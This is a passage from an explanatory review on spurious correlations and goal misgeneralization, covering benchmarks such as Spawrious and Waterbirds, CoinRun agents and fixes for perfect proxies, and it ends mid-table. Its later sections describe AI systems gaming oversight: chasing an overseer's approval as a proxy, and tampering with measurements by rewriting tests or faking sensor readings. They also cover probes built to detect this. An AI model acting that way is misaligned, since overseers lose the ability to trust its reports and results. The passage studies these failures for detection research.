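Group DRO already scores about 90% on the worst group in Waterbirds, which leaves little room to show improvement. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a harder benchmark, with 152,064 images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, generated with Stable Diffusion. Each breed has the same number of images, so balancing the classes can't help.

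In the simpler version, each breed has its own background in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in another. At test time, each breed appears only on a background it never had in training. In the other version, pairs of breeds share pairs of backgrounds. On its hardest setting, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear only on mountains and in deserts. The two pairs swap backgrounds for the test.

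The table gives accuracy for two sizes of network, averaged over six settings, and for the larger network on that hardest setting.

| Method | Smaller network | Larger network | Larger network, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.1% | 70.2% | 58.7% |
| Group DRO | 63.5% | 72.6% | 60.9% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 60.6% | 71.9% | 60.9% |
| CORAL | 70.8% | 77.5% | 68.0% |
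| MMD-AAE | 71.9% | 70.2% | 54.4% |

All the methods scored 98% or 99% on new pictures from the training distribution. Group DRO gained little because Lynch and colleagues used the DomainBed version, which reweights whole environments. In the simpler version of the benchmark, any mixture of the two environments still has between 87% and 97% of each breed on its usual background, so no weighting makes the training data resemble the test data.

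CORAL beat ordinary training here by more than seven points, though it made almost no difference on DomainBed and lowered accuracy on most of WILDS. The ranking also changed with the network. MMD-AAE, which like CORAL makes features match across environments, was the best method on the smaller network but no better than ordinary training on the larger one. Scores are low partly because Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how badly ordinary training did.

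### What "spurious" covers

The benchmarks may also disagree because their designers object to spurious correlations on different grounds. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) identifies four such grounds from a survey of 200 papers: relevance, generalizability, human-likeness and harmfulness.

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the available labels. ImageNet has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish, and one of its pictures shows a person posing with their catch. Only the fish counts as relevant, because ImageNet has no "angler" class. Whether a correlation generalizes depends on which future data one has in mind, since every correlation fails somewhere. People often complain that networks that rely on texture instead of shape are not human-like, but a hospital might want a system that notices what doctors miss.

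Avoiding harm can conflict directly with generalizing to new data. Online comments that mention minorities are more often abusive, and this is likely to stay true. A toxicity detector that uses this correlation may therefore do well on new data and still censor harmless comments. CivilComments treats the correlation as spurious, while Camelyon17 tests whether models rely on cues that stop working at a new hospital. A method that suits one aim may not suit the other, so benchmarks would still disagree to some extent even if the datasets had no faults.

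Bell and colleagues argue that researchers should not use CelebA as a benchmark because its binary gender label, assigned by outside annotators, reinforces views that could harm non-binary people.

### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Vision-language models can classify images from a written description, with no training on the benchmark, but they still show a gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, one version of CLIP tested this way scored 75.3% on average and 47.2% on the worst group.

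*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 vision-language models on CelebA and UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars picture shows a city or country type of car with two proxies for that type, a city or country background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with model size and with training-data size.

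| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones did 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars on average, although in some comparisons the larger model did better. Models trained on a carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the filtering, but the two sets of models also differ in design.

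These benchmarks do not agree closely either. Only six models were in the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars, compared with about two expected by chance. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

Outsiders seldom know what data those systems were trained on, so they can't count its minority groups. Instead, researchers look for pictures that contradict patterns a model has probably learned. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) pairs ordinary images with edited ones, for example to test whether a model counts the wings actually shown. The test images in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) include a pink tiger and a one-legged dog. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) collected image-text pairs that violate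 common sense.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started from mistakes that GPT-4o had made on real questions about images, and kept those that seemed to come from a spurious correlation. The resulting benchmark has 1,364 multiple-choice questions covering 124 kinds of correlation. The best of 15 models got 37.1% right. The benchmark overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because its questions came from known failures. Fine-tuning on artificial examples of some kinds of correlation raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the model also improved on kinds it had not trained on.

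Newer models do better on tests like these but still score lower when a spurious cue conflicts with the correct answer. *CueClash* (2026) tests whether models judge objects' arrangement in three-dimensional space or rely on their positions in the flat picture. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96.3% when the two agreed and 75.0% when they conflicted, a gap of 21 points. Reasoning step by step narrowed the gap to 17 points, and stating the exact thresholds for each relation narrowed it to 12. When the model received the objects' ground coordinates and numerical definitions instead of a picture, it scored 99.0% in both conditions, so it could work out the relations when it didn't have to read them from an image.

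## Is goal misgeneralization the same failure, and who described it first?

Nearly all the systems tested so far label their inputs or answer questions about them. Alignment researchers worry more about systems that act, because such a system might skilfully pursue a proxy for the intended goal. They call this failure goal misgeneralization. The system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

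### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated 100,000 training levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing a few routes, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

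For the test, they moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and reaching the end had always gone together, so the end of the level was a perfect proxy, meaning one that agrees with the intended signal on every training example.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so its success rate means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment and reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even that small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before. (Rohin Shah,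 who co-led this work, is not the Shah of the simplicity-bias experiments.) The original agent was not completely indifferent to the coin, however, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have.

Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, which made the agent go for the coin far more often. Networks trained on Waterbirds still rely on the proxy even though 5% of the images contradict it. The most likely reason for the difference is the number of exceptions, about 2,000 levels compared with 240 images, few enough for a network to memorize. Exceptions were less effective in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese in the top right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying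 the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

It is also hard to say exactly which goal the CoinRun agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. It went through and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. But the agent's critic, a second component used in training to estimate how much reward is still to come, had learned from the same rewards to follow a different proxy. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when the coin was removed from view.

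### Two definitions

To call this a wrong goal, one has to distinguish it from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues do so by comparing two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other as a "device" d that follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible they are beforehand:

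$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they constructed to imitate each kind of failure. When a path led efficiently to the goal's old position, the negative logarithms of $p_{\text{agt}}$ and $p_{\text{dev}}$ were 14.1 and 30, so $p_{\text{agt}}$ was about $e^{15.9}$, or 8 million, times as large. When the path mostly wandered at random, they were 72 and 69, which favours the device explanation by a factor of about 20. Both results were correct, but Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. They did not apply the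 definition to CoinRun.

Shah and colleagues offer a looser definition that covers any learning system. The model must behave badly in the new setting by the intended standard, but still have the capabilities to do well. They provisionally count a capability as present if a little more training or a suitable prompt would bring it out. The model's behaviour must also be consistent with some other goal, meaning it could be described as doing a different task well. The model does not need to represent a goal internally.

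One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the computer had to ask for. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user had answered. The instructions stated the intended rule, which was to give the value once all the variables were known, but a rule of always asking at least one question fitted the ten examples equally well.

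### How far the two failures match

Goal misgeneralization and reliance on spurious correlations can be seen as the same failure because they have the same cause. Two rules do about equally well in training, and the learning algorithm's inductive biases determine which one the model learns. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy that is simpler than the intended goal or that gives more frequent feedback. Research on simplicity bias found that classifiers also tend to learn simpler rules.

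The failure can occur even when the training data distinguishes the two rules. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step games in which it earned reward for apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields protected it but earned nothing. Monsters were nearly always present in training, so collecting shields was usually wise. In 200-step games, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Its training rewards had distinguished apples from shields, just as the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set distinguish bird type from background.

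Shah and colleagues write that spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization". One of their examples is the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues, to which they attribute the goal of detecting the hospital. The network's test results do not support that description. All the Indiana images came from the same hospital system, so detecting the hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.5 there, but the network scored 0.815. It had also learned to detect pneumonia, and the hospital cue distorted its predictions.

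Waterbirds is a doubtful case for a similar reason. It meets the condition about capabilities, since refitting the last layer makes the network accurate on every group. But even before refitting, the network labels most waterbirds on land correctly, so it does not perform the task of naming the background well. The Dominoes images fit better. When the spurious digit always matched the label in training, the network followed it on every image in the worst group, though a linear probe could still tell the 7s from the 9s. Of the classifiers described so far, this one is the most like the CoinRun agent, which had also learned from a perfect proxy.

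The argument that the two failures differ concerns what happens after the proxy fails. Langosco and colleagues stress that the CoinRun agent kept its skills and that skills can be put to use. In reinforcement learning, they can roughly separate skills from goals by treating skills as knowledge of how the environment works and goals as knowledge of what earns reward. They think this separation is difficult in supervised learning, where a misclassified bird is just an error. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a practical consequence for an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring them. Better predictions would normally make the agent more reliable in new situations, but if the scoring is biased, they make it better at achieving the wrong thing.

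Shah and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent in a three-dimensional game. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. They report that when the expert was replaced by a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe the penalties, and scored far worse than an agent acting at random.

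Classifiers can also do worse than chance. One that uses only the background would get every waterbird on land wrong. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues had already made a similar distinction for classifiers in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They describe networks that confidently classify an abstract pattern as a guitar, and argue that such networks do generalize, but not "in the intended direction". Agents and classifiers differ more in the consequences of their mistakes. A classifier's mistake ends with a wrong label unless someone acts on it, whereas each action of an agent changes the situation it faces next, so a capable agent with the wrong goal can move steadily towards a bad outcome.

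Goal misgeneralization is therefore best understood as a special case of reliance on a spurious feature. It has the same cause, but also requires the system to competently pursue a goal other than the intended one. This overlap makes it worth trying remedies from each field in the other. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) makes this argument systematically, matching particular causes of distribution shift to particular safety problems.

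Not every failure called a shortcut is goal misgeneralization. Geirhos and colleagues include among their examples an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. Alignment researchers treat that as a flaw in the reward, because pausing scored well on the reward as written. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scored badly on a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both problems at once.

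### Treating alignment as generalization

A recent theory covers both kinds of failure without distinguishing them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, begin with familiar cases, including a cow detector that relies on grass. They propose describing what people want through a large collection of requirements instead of a single training objective. Each requirement consists of a loss ℓ, a distribution of examples D and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. The aim is a model h with a low probability of violating a requirement drawn from the whole collection, $\mathcal{T}$, even though training used only some of them:

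$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell, D, \tau) \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \ell(h, x) > \tau \right]$$

Setting a maximum error rate for each of the four groups in Waterbirds would give four requirements. As with group DRO, a model that failed on waterbirds on land could not make up for it by doing better on landbirds on land. But group DRO protects only groups in the training data, while this objective also counts requirements that training left out.

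Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then calculate how much testing it takes to estimate the difference between a model's performance on the training requirements and on the whole collection. They score each violation by the square of the excess loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of ε and a permitted failure probability of δ, their simplest method needs this many new requirements:

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8 \ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

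For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 3,506 independently chosen requirements, with ten examples for each. These would reveal the CoinRun agent's failure only if some of them involved a coin in an unusual place. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture people's intentions remains an open problem. Their measure also gives the same score to an agent that gets stuck and one that runs expertly past the coin, if both collect it equally often. It can detect that something went wrong, but not which of these two failures occurred, the distinction that Langosco and colleagues consider most important.

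### Causal confusion and scale

Systems that learn to act by copying people fall between the misclassified bird and the CoinRun agent. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the recordings show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake only when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so it can't prompt the network to start braking. A network that can't see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

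They found the same pattern in several simple control tasks and video games after adding the previous action to the network's input. They also cite another team's results from a realistic driving simulator. A network given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one without it, but had 6.49 collisions compared with 3.38. Their remedy is to train one policy that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs. They then try different subsets in the environment, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions.

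The car that waits for its own brake light before braking drives badly rather than pursuing another goal, so learning a proxy can also make a system incompetent. The kind of failure depends on whether following the proxy is still a coherent plan in the new situation.

In 2022, alignment researchers debated whether such causal confusion would disappear as models grew and trained on more data. One argument that it might persist is that the data can omit relevant variables. Suppose 90% of people wearing shorts buy ice cream when it is sunny and 10% do when it is not, but the data do not record the weather. In a place where 90% of shorts-wearers are out in the sun, 82% of them buy ice cream. In a place where only 30% are, 34% do. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both places would predict 58% for each, and adding more data in the same proportions would not change that. The risk for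 alignment is that developers may train a model to predict and then let it make decisions, in which case a model that treats the correlation as causal might hand out shorts to increase ice cream sales.

Critics objected that a large network may infer the weather from other clues, such as a mention of sunscreen. Text also contains a great deal of explicit knowledge about causes, and people learn most of their science from reading too. Further training while the model acts could correct any remaining spurious correlations, although defenders of the argument replied that more training on average loss might only replace old ones with new ones. One participant thought researchers should solve Waterbirds first, since ordinary training fails there even though its training data includes counterexamples. Another pointed to last-layer retraining as evidence that networks learn the right features anyway.

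The missing-variable argument is correct for a model that has no clue to the hidden variable, but it gives little indication of how often large models lack such clues. Claude Opus 5.5's results on CueClash suggest that some confusion persists as models scale, even when they are given the relevant information.

### Who described it first

Researchers in ordinary machine learning described the general failure long before alignment researchers did. Geirhos and colleagues list the Clever Hans effect among its older names, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people. Alignment researchers added the idea that a system might keep its abilities while its goal changed.

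*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the most influential early account. It concerns trained models that search for the actions that best serve an internal objective. Training selects such a model for its outputs, not directly for its objective, so the model may end up with a stand-in for the intended objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this proxy alignment. For example, an agent trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red may navigate skilfully to other red objects in a new maze with blue doors. Similarly, a cleaning robot that has learned to value dust in its vacuum cleaner may clean floors well until it finds that it can collect more by vacuuming the soil in a potted plant.

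Hubinger and colleagues compare the difficulty of identifying an objective from training data with why classifiers fail on new data. They also describe a complication that does not arise for classifiers. If pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, an agent that values the light and one that values pressing the button will behave identically. The timing of the reward shows that it is for the light, but training that selects on behaviour alone can't distinguish the two agents.

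Hubinger and colleagues deliberately included no experiments in their paper because they expected the problem mainly in more advanced systems. Langosco and colleagues provided the experiments two years later and showed that the failure does not require a model that searches internally. They credit Hubinger's paper and an online essay from the same year as perhaps the first explicit statements of the distinction, and trace informal discussion of related worries to at least 2016.

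In the same year, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed distributional shift as one of five practical research problems for preventing accidents. The main steps after that were these:

| Date | Work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Made distribution shift part of a safety research agenda |
| 2018 | Studies of X-rays, camera traps and sentence pairs | Measured reliance on proxies in existing data |
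| May 2019 | de Haan and colleagues | Showed that systems trained by imitation can mistake effects for causes |
| June 2019 | Hubinger and colleagues | Described proxy alignment, without experiments |
| November 2019 | Sagawa and colleagues | Introduced Waterbirds and applied group DRO to large networks |
| April 2020 | Geirhos and colleagues | Brought many known failures together as shortcut learning |
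| May 2021 | Langosco and colleagues | Demonstrated the failure in CoinRun, as "objective robustness failure" |
| October 2022 | Shah and colleagues | Extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning |

Rohin Shah suggested the current name, "goal misgeneralization", to Langosco and colleagues, who used it in the version of their paper they published in 2022.

### Shared funding and people

The dates suggest that two groups reached the same idea independently, and the origins of group DRO partly support this. In discussing related work, Sagawa and colleagues connect the method to robust optimization, fairness research and causal inference, and do not mention alignment. However, people concerned about advanced AI helped fund the research.

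Percy Liang, one of Sagawa's co-authors, leads a research group at Stanford. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for the group's research on AI safety and alignment, as part of the foundation's work on potential catastrophic risks (*Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, 2017). The grant was to cover about 20% of Liang's research time and three graduate students. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge an Open Philanthropy award without identifying it. It was probably this one, since their paper appeared about halfway through the grant period.

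Liang's initial plan named four possible topics: defending models against adversarial attacks, verifying that their code is correct, having them represent their own uncertainty, and specifying goals in something like ordinary language. Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems were most promising and left the agenda open, without commissioning work on spurious correlations. It also wanted to train younger researchers and establish AI safety as a field. Liang expected the work to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning relates to risks from advanced AI. The foundation said it would base any renewal partly on its advisers' assessment of the research, and it later recommended another $1,500,000 over three years.

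Another grant comes closer to the idea behind group DRO. The Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* describes an award of $255,160 to Liang for making AI systems safe to deploy. Liang proposed replacing training for one target distribution with minimax optimization, which prepares a model for the worst case within a "safe" family of distributions. Group DRO does this with a family of mixtures of known groups. The general technique was older and came from outside AI safety, but Liang proposed it here explicitly as safety research.

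Langosco and colleagues also had support from Open Philanthropy, and co-author David Krueger had worked on a method for domain generalization. They suggest that agents might misgeneralize goals less if they learned features whose relation to the reward stays the same across varied environments. Invariant risk minimization tries to do the same for labels.

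## What can be done when the proxy fits every training label?

Most of the methods described so far give more weight to examples that contradict the proxy, but no such examples exist when the proxy fits every training label. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end, and in the most extreme Dominoes images, the digit always matched the label.

Suppose someone removes the 240 minority images from the Waterbirds training set, leaving only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A classifier that uses only the bird can fit both groups perfectly, and so can one that uses only the background. Group DRO minimizes the larger of the two group losses, which is zero for both classifiers. Reweighting the groups doesn't help, because the weighted loss is also zero for both. Just Train Twice and similar methods look for minority examples among a model's mistakes, but this training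 set no longer has any minority examples.

When the proxy fits every training label, the labels no longer show which task the designers intended. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*. Suppose the task were to classify the background instead of the bird, with 0 for water and 1 for land. Every training image would keep its current label. An algorithm given only the images and numeric labels will therefore treat the two tasks identically, and a classifier that is good at one must fail at the other whenever the bird and background conflict. Any solution needs information beyond these images and labels.

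### Why alignment researchers study this case

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a concern that an overseer's approval could become a perfect proxy for good behaviour. If the training tasks are easy enough for overseers to judge every output correctly, they approve of an output exactly when it is good, so "do what is good" and "do what the overseer will approve of" fit the training labels equally well. The two rules can lead to different behaviour on harder tasks, where a bad output can look good to the overseer.

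Exceptions to the proxy are harder to collect for this problem than for Waterbirds. Anyone can correctly label a gull in a forest. But an overseer who is fooled by a bad output will approve it, so the label will match the proxy. Adding such examples would teach the model the wrong rule unless someone found the correct label another way.

### Waterbirds without exceptions

Waterbirds-100% is a version of the benchmark in which the background matches the bird in every training image. Liu and colleagues compared methods on it and on the usual version, where the background matches in 95% of training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

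| Method | 95% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| Training with the hint "bird" | 84.4% | 79.7% |

With ordinary training, the network still classified almost half of the worst group correctly, even though the bird matched the background in every training image, presumably because it had learned about birds in pretraining. Its accuracy on that group varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points.

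Group DRO's gain of ten points can't have come from minority images, because the training set had none. Fixed equal weights for the two remaining groups did just as well (56.4%), which suggests that the gain came from balancing the two labels. Last-layer retraining hardly helped. It had worked well for Kirichenko and colleagues after training without minority images, but they included those images when they retrained the last layer.

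The last method in the table, SupER, gets its outside information from a single word. It asks CLIP, the model trained on captioned images, which parts of a picture matter for the description "bird". The word is the same for every picture, so it gives no clue about which birds are waterbirds. SupER then trains a network whose internal features fall into two sets, each with its own classifier. An extra penalty pushes one classifier to rely on the regions that CLIP picked out and the other to rely on the rest:

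$$\lVert M_{\text{CLIP}} - M_{\text{in}} \rVert^2 + \lVert (1 - M_{\text{CLIP}}) - M_{\text{out}} \rVert^2$$

Here $M_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's map of the picture, with values from 0 to 1. The other two maps show which regions influence each classifier. After training, only the classifier that relies on the bird regions makes predictions.

Its score of 79.7% is close to what seems possible with this kind of network. When Liu and colleagues cut away the backgrounds before both training and testing, ordinary training reached 83.0%. But guidance from a vision-language model is not always enough, since GALS, an earlier method that also uses it, scored only 55.0%.

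The hint also has to be specific. On Spawrious's dog pictures, changing it from "dog" to "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points on average. And it can't distinguish two features of the same object. In CelebA, for example, hair colour and gender both show in the face, so the hint "face" would not indicate which one a network should use. Based on their analysis of a linear model, Liu and colleagues recommend using both features in such cases, to guard against choosing the wrong one.

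### Training classifiers that disagree

Another approach is to learn several rules that fit the labels and leave the choice between them until later. Lee, Yao and Finn proposed a method of this kind in 2022, called DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate". It trains one network with several output layers, or heads. Every head must fit the labelled data, but the heads must also make statistically independent predictions on a second, unlabelled set of data. For two heads, the training penalizes the mutual information between their predictions, $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$:

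$$I(\hat{y}_1; \hat{y}_2) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \, \ln \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a, b) is how often the first head predicts a while the second predicts b. Suppose all four combinations of bird and background are equally common in the unlabelled pictures. If both heads follow the background, they always agree, and each label comes up half the time, so the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69. If one follows the background and the other follows the bird, all four combinations of predictions are equally common and the penalty is zero. Both pairs fit the labelled data perfectly, but the pair that learned two different features has the lower penalty.

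The method works only if the unlabelled data contain cases where the features conflict. If the background matched the bird there too, a model head that uses the bird and one that uses the background would always agree, and the method would gain nothing by learning both. Such data are often available where the model will be used, such as in a new hospital.

Someone must then pick a head, for instance by labelling a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree. With one bird head and one background head, a single correctly labelled waterbird on land could show which head tracks the bird. This step is much harder when the proxy is an overseer's approval, because the heads would disagree on outputs that look good but are bad, which overseers are most likely to misjudge.

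It is also hard to define what makes two classifiers different. *Different way classifiers can be diverse* considers comparing how two models rank many items, but identifies a problem with training models to differ in this way. If the task is easy, the second model can solve it just as the first does and then reverse the order within each class. For instance, the most obvious waterbirds would get the lowest scores among waterbirds, while still scoring above every landbird. The rankings would differ greatly, but both models would be using the same feature. Mutual information between predicted labels is less vulnerable to this trick, because it stays high when two heads always give the same label or always give opposite ones.

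In 2022, the start-up Aligned AI ran a public challenge on this problem for alignment researchers. Its dataset, HappyFaces, consists of portraits with a word written on them. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and the others the word "SAD", so the labels fit both the expression and the text. Entrants had to separate the two features using unlabelled pictures, in which expression and text could conflict. One researcher pointed out that HappyFaces differed from Waterbirds mainly in having a perfect correlation, and that filtering Waterbirds would produce an equally hard but more natural test. Waterbirds-100% is a version of Waterbirds with a perfect correlation.

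### Detecting tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) study a version of the problem closer to the concern about approval. They assume that people will often judge an AI system's work by indirect measurements, such as whether a program passes its tests. A capable system might learn to tamper with the measurements instead of doing the work, for example by rewriting the tests so that they always pass.

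They built four datasets, each with a hidden truth and several measurements that are supposed to reveal it.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | Hidden truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Python code that simulates a robber and a protector | The vault's shine, hardness and printed contents | Whether the diamond is still there |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks, as predicted by GPT-4 | Whether the company would really have the money, as judged by GPT-4 |
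| Text properties | A text with a list of conditional editing instructions | Whether the edited text contains positive emotion, predictions and a film reference | Whether the text meets the last condition on the list |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, a program and its test cases | The test results | Whether the program is correct |

In one of the vault examples, the robber's code removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector's code has replaced the functions that report the vault's shine and contents with ones that always return the values for a diamond. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, and call it a real positive when the diamond is still there.

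Each dataset has a trusted part, made of simple examples in which the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted part, which includes fake positives. The detector may train on both parts, but in the untrusted part it sees only the measurements. So the measurements are a perfect proxy wherever the truth is known, and none of their failures are labeled. Roger and colleagues scored detectors by how often they ranked a random real positive above a random fake one.

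Roger and colleagues tested a technique modelled on last-layer retraining. It fine-tunes a language model to predict the measurements on all the data, freezes it, and fits a new linear probe on the trusted part. To predict the measurements, the model should have to represent whether the diamond is there, and the probe should find this information. But the trusted part contains no tampering, so a probe that predicts "all the measurements are positive" fits it as well as one that predicts "the diamond is there". Roger and colleagues note that methods that give rare examples more weight can't be used directly here, because there are no known cases of tampering to reweight.

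On the generated stories, probes fitted to the trusted part did significantly worse than chance, ranking fake positives above real ones more often than not. This may be because the trusted stories are simple, while in the untrusted ones the AI often makes a real profit by means that sound like tampering, such as hacking or forgery. A probe that learned to recognize plain, honest success could give many real positives low scores.

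Another technique uses failed tampering attempts. If an attempt succeeds on only two of three measurements, they will be inconsistent, so an observer can tell that something went wrong. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, then used it to look for signs of tampering in examples where every measurement was positive. This technique performed best on the generated stories and beat the simple baselines on text properties, though in both cases it fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers.

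On the vault dataset, four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. On function correctness, none did. The models there predicted the measurements poorly, so their activations may have contained little information about the truth. Roger and colleagues consider it unrealistic that neither function correctness nor text properties includes failed tampering that leaves strong evidence behind.

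The tampering experiments used fairly small language models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote the tampering into the data. None of the models had learned to avoid detection, as a model might if its training penalized detected tampering. Other researchers later got more encouraging results. They trained language models to give false answers in certain contexts and found that probes on the middle layers generalized well from truthful contexts to untruthful ones, and from easy questions to hard ones. The models still represented the right answer internally when they gave a false one.

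### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

*Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues, introduces SHIFT, a method that uses human judgement as a source of information outside the training data. A person inspects the features that a classifier relies on and removes those they judge irrelevant to the task. The data need not contain any exceptions to the proxy, and the person doesn't have to know in advance what the proxy is.

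Individual neurons are a poor basis for such an inspection, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An activation vector x becomes

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i$$

where each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, b is a constant vector, and most of the coefficients $f_i(x)$ are zero for any given text. Many of these features respond to something that a person can recognize, such as words associated with women.

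SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss on the training data, and keep the ones with large effects.
2. Look at texts that activate each of these features, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still removed.

The exact effect of a feature is the change in loss when it is set to zero. There are too many features to test one at a time, so the method estimates the effects from gradients. To a first approximation, the effect of a feature with activation f is

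$$L(f = 0) - L(f) \approx -f \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

If a feature has an activation of 2 and the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation is −0.3, setting the activation to zero should raise the loss by about 0.6. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version of this estimate that averages the gradient over ten points between the feature's activation and zero.

The researchers tested SHIFT on *Bias in Bios*, a collection of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The first step produced 67 features, of which they judged 55 irrelevant. The table shows the classifier's accuracy and how often its output matched the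 person's gender, where 50% means it ignored gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
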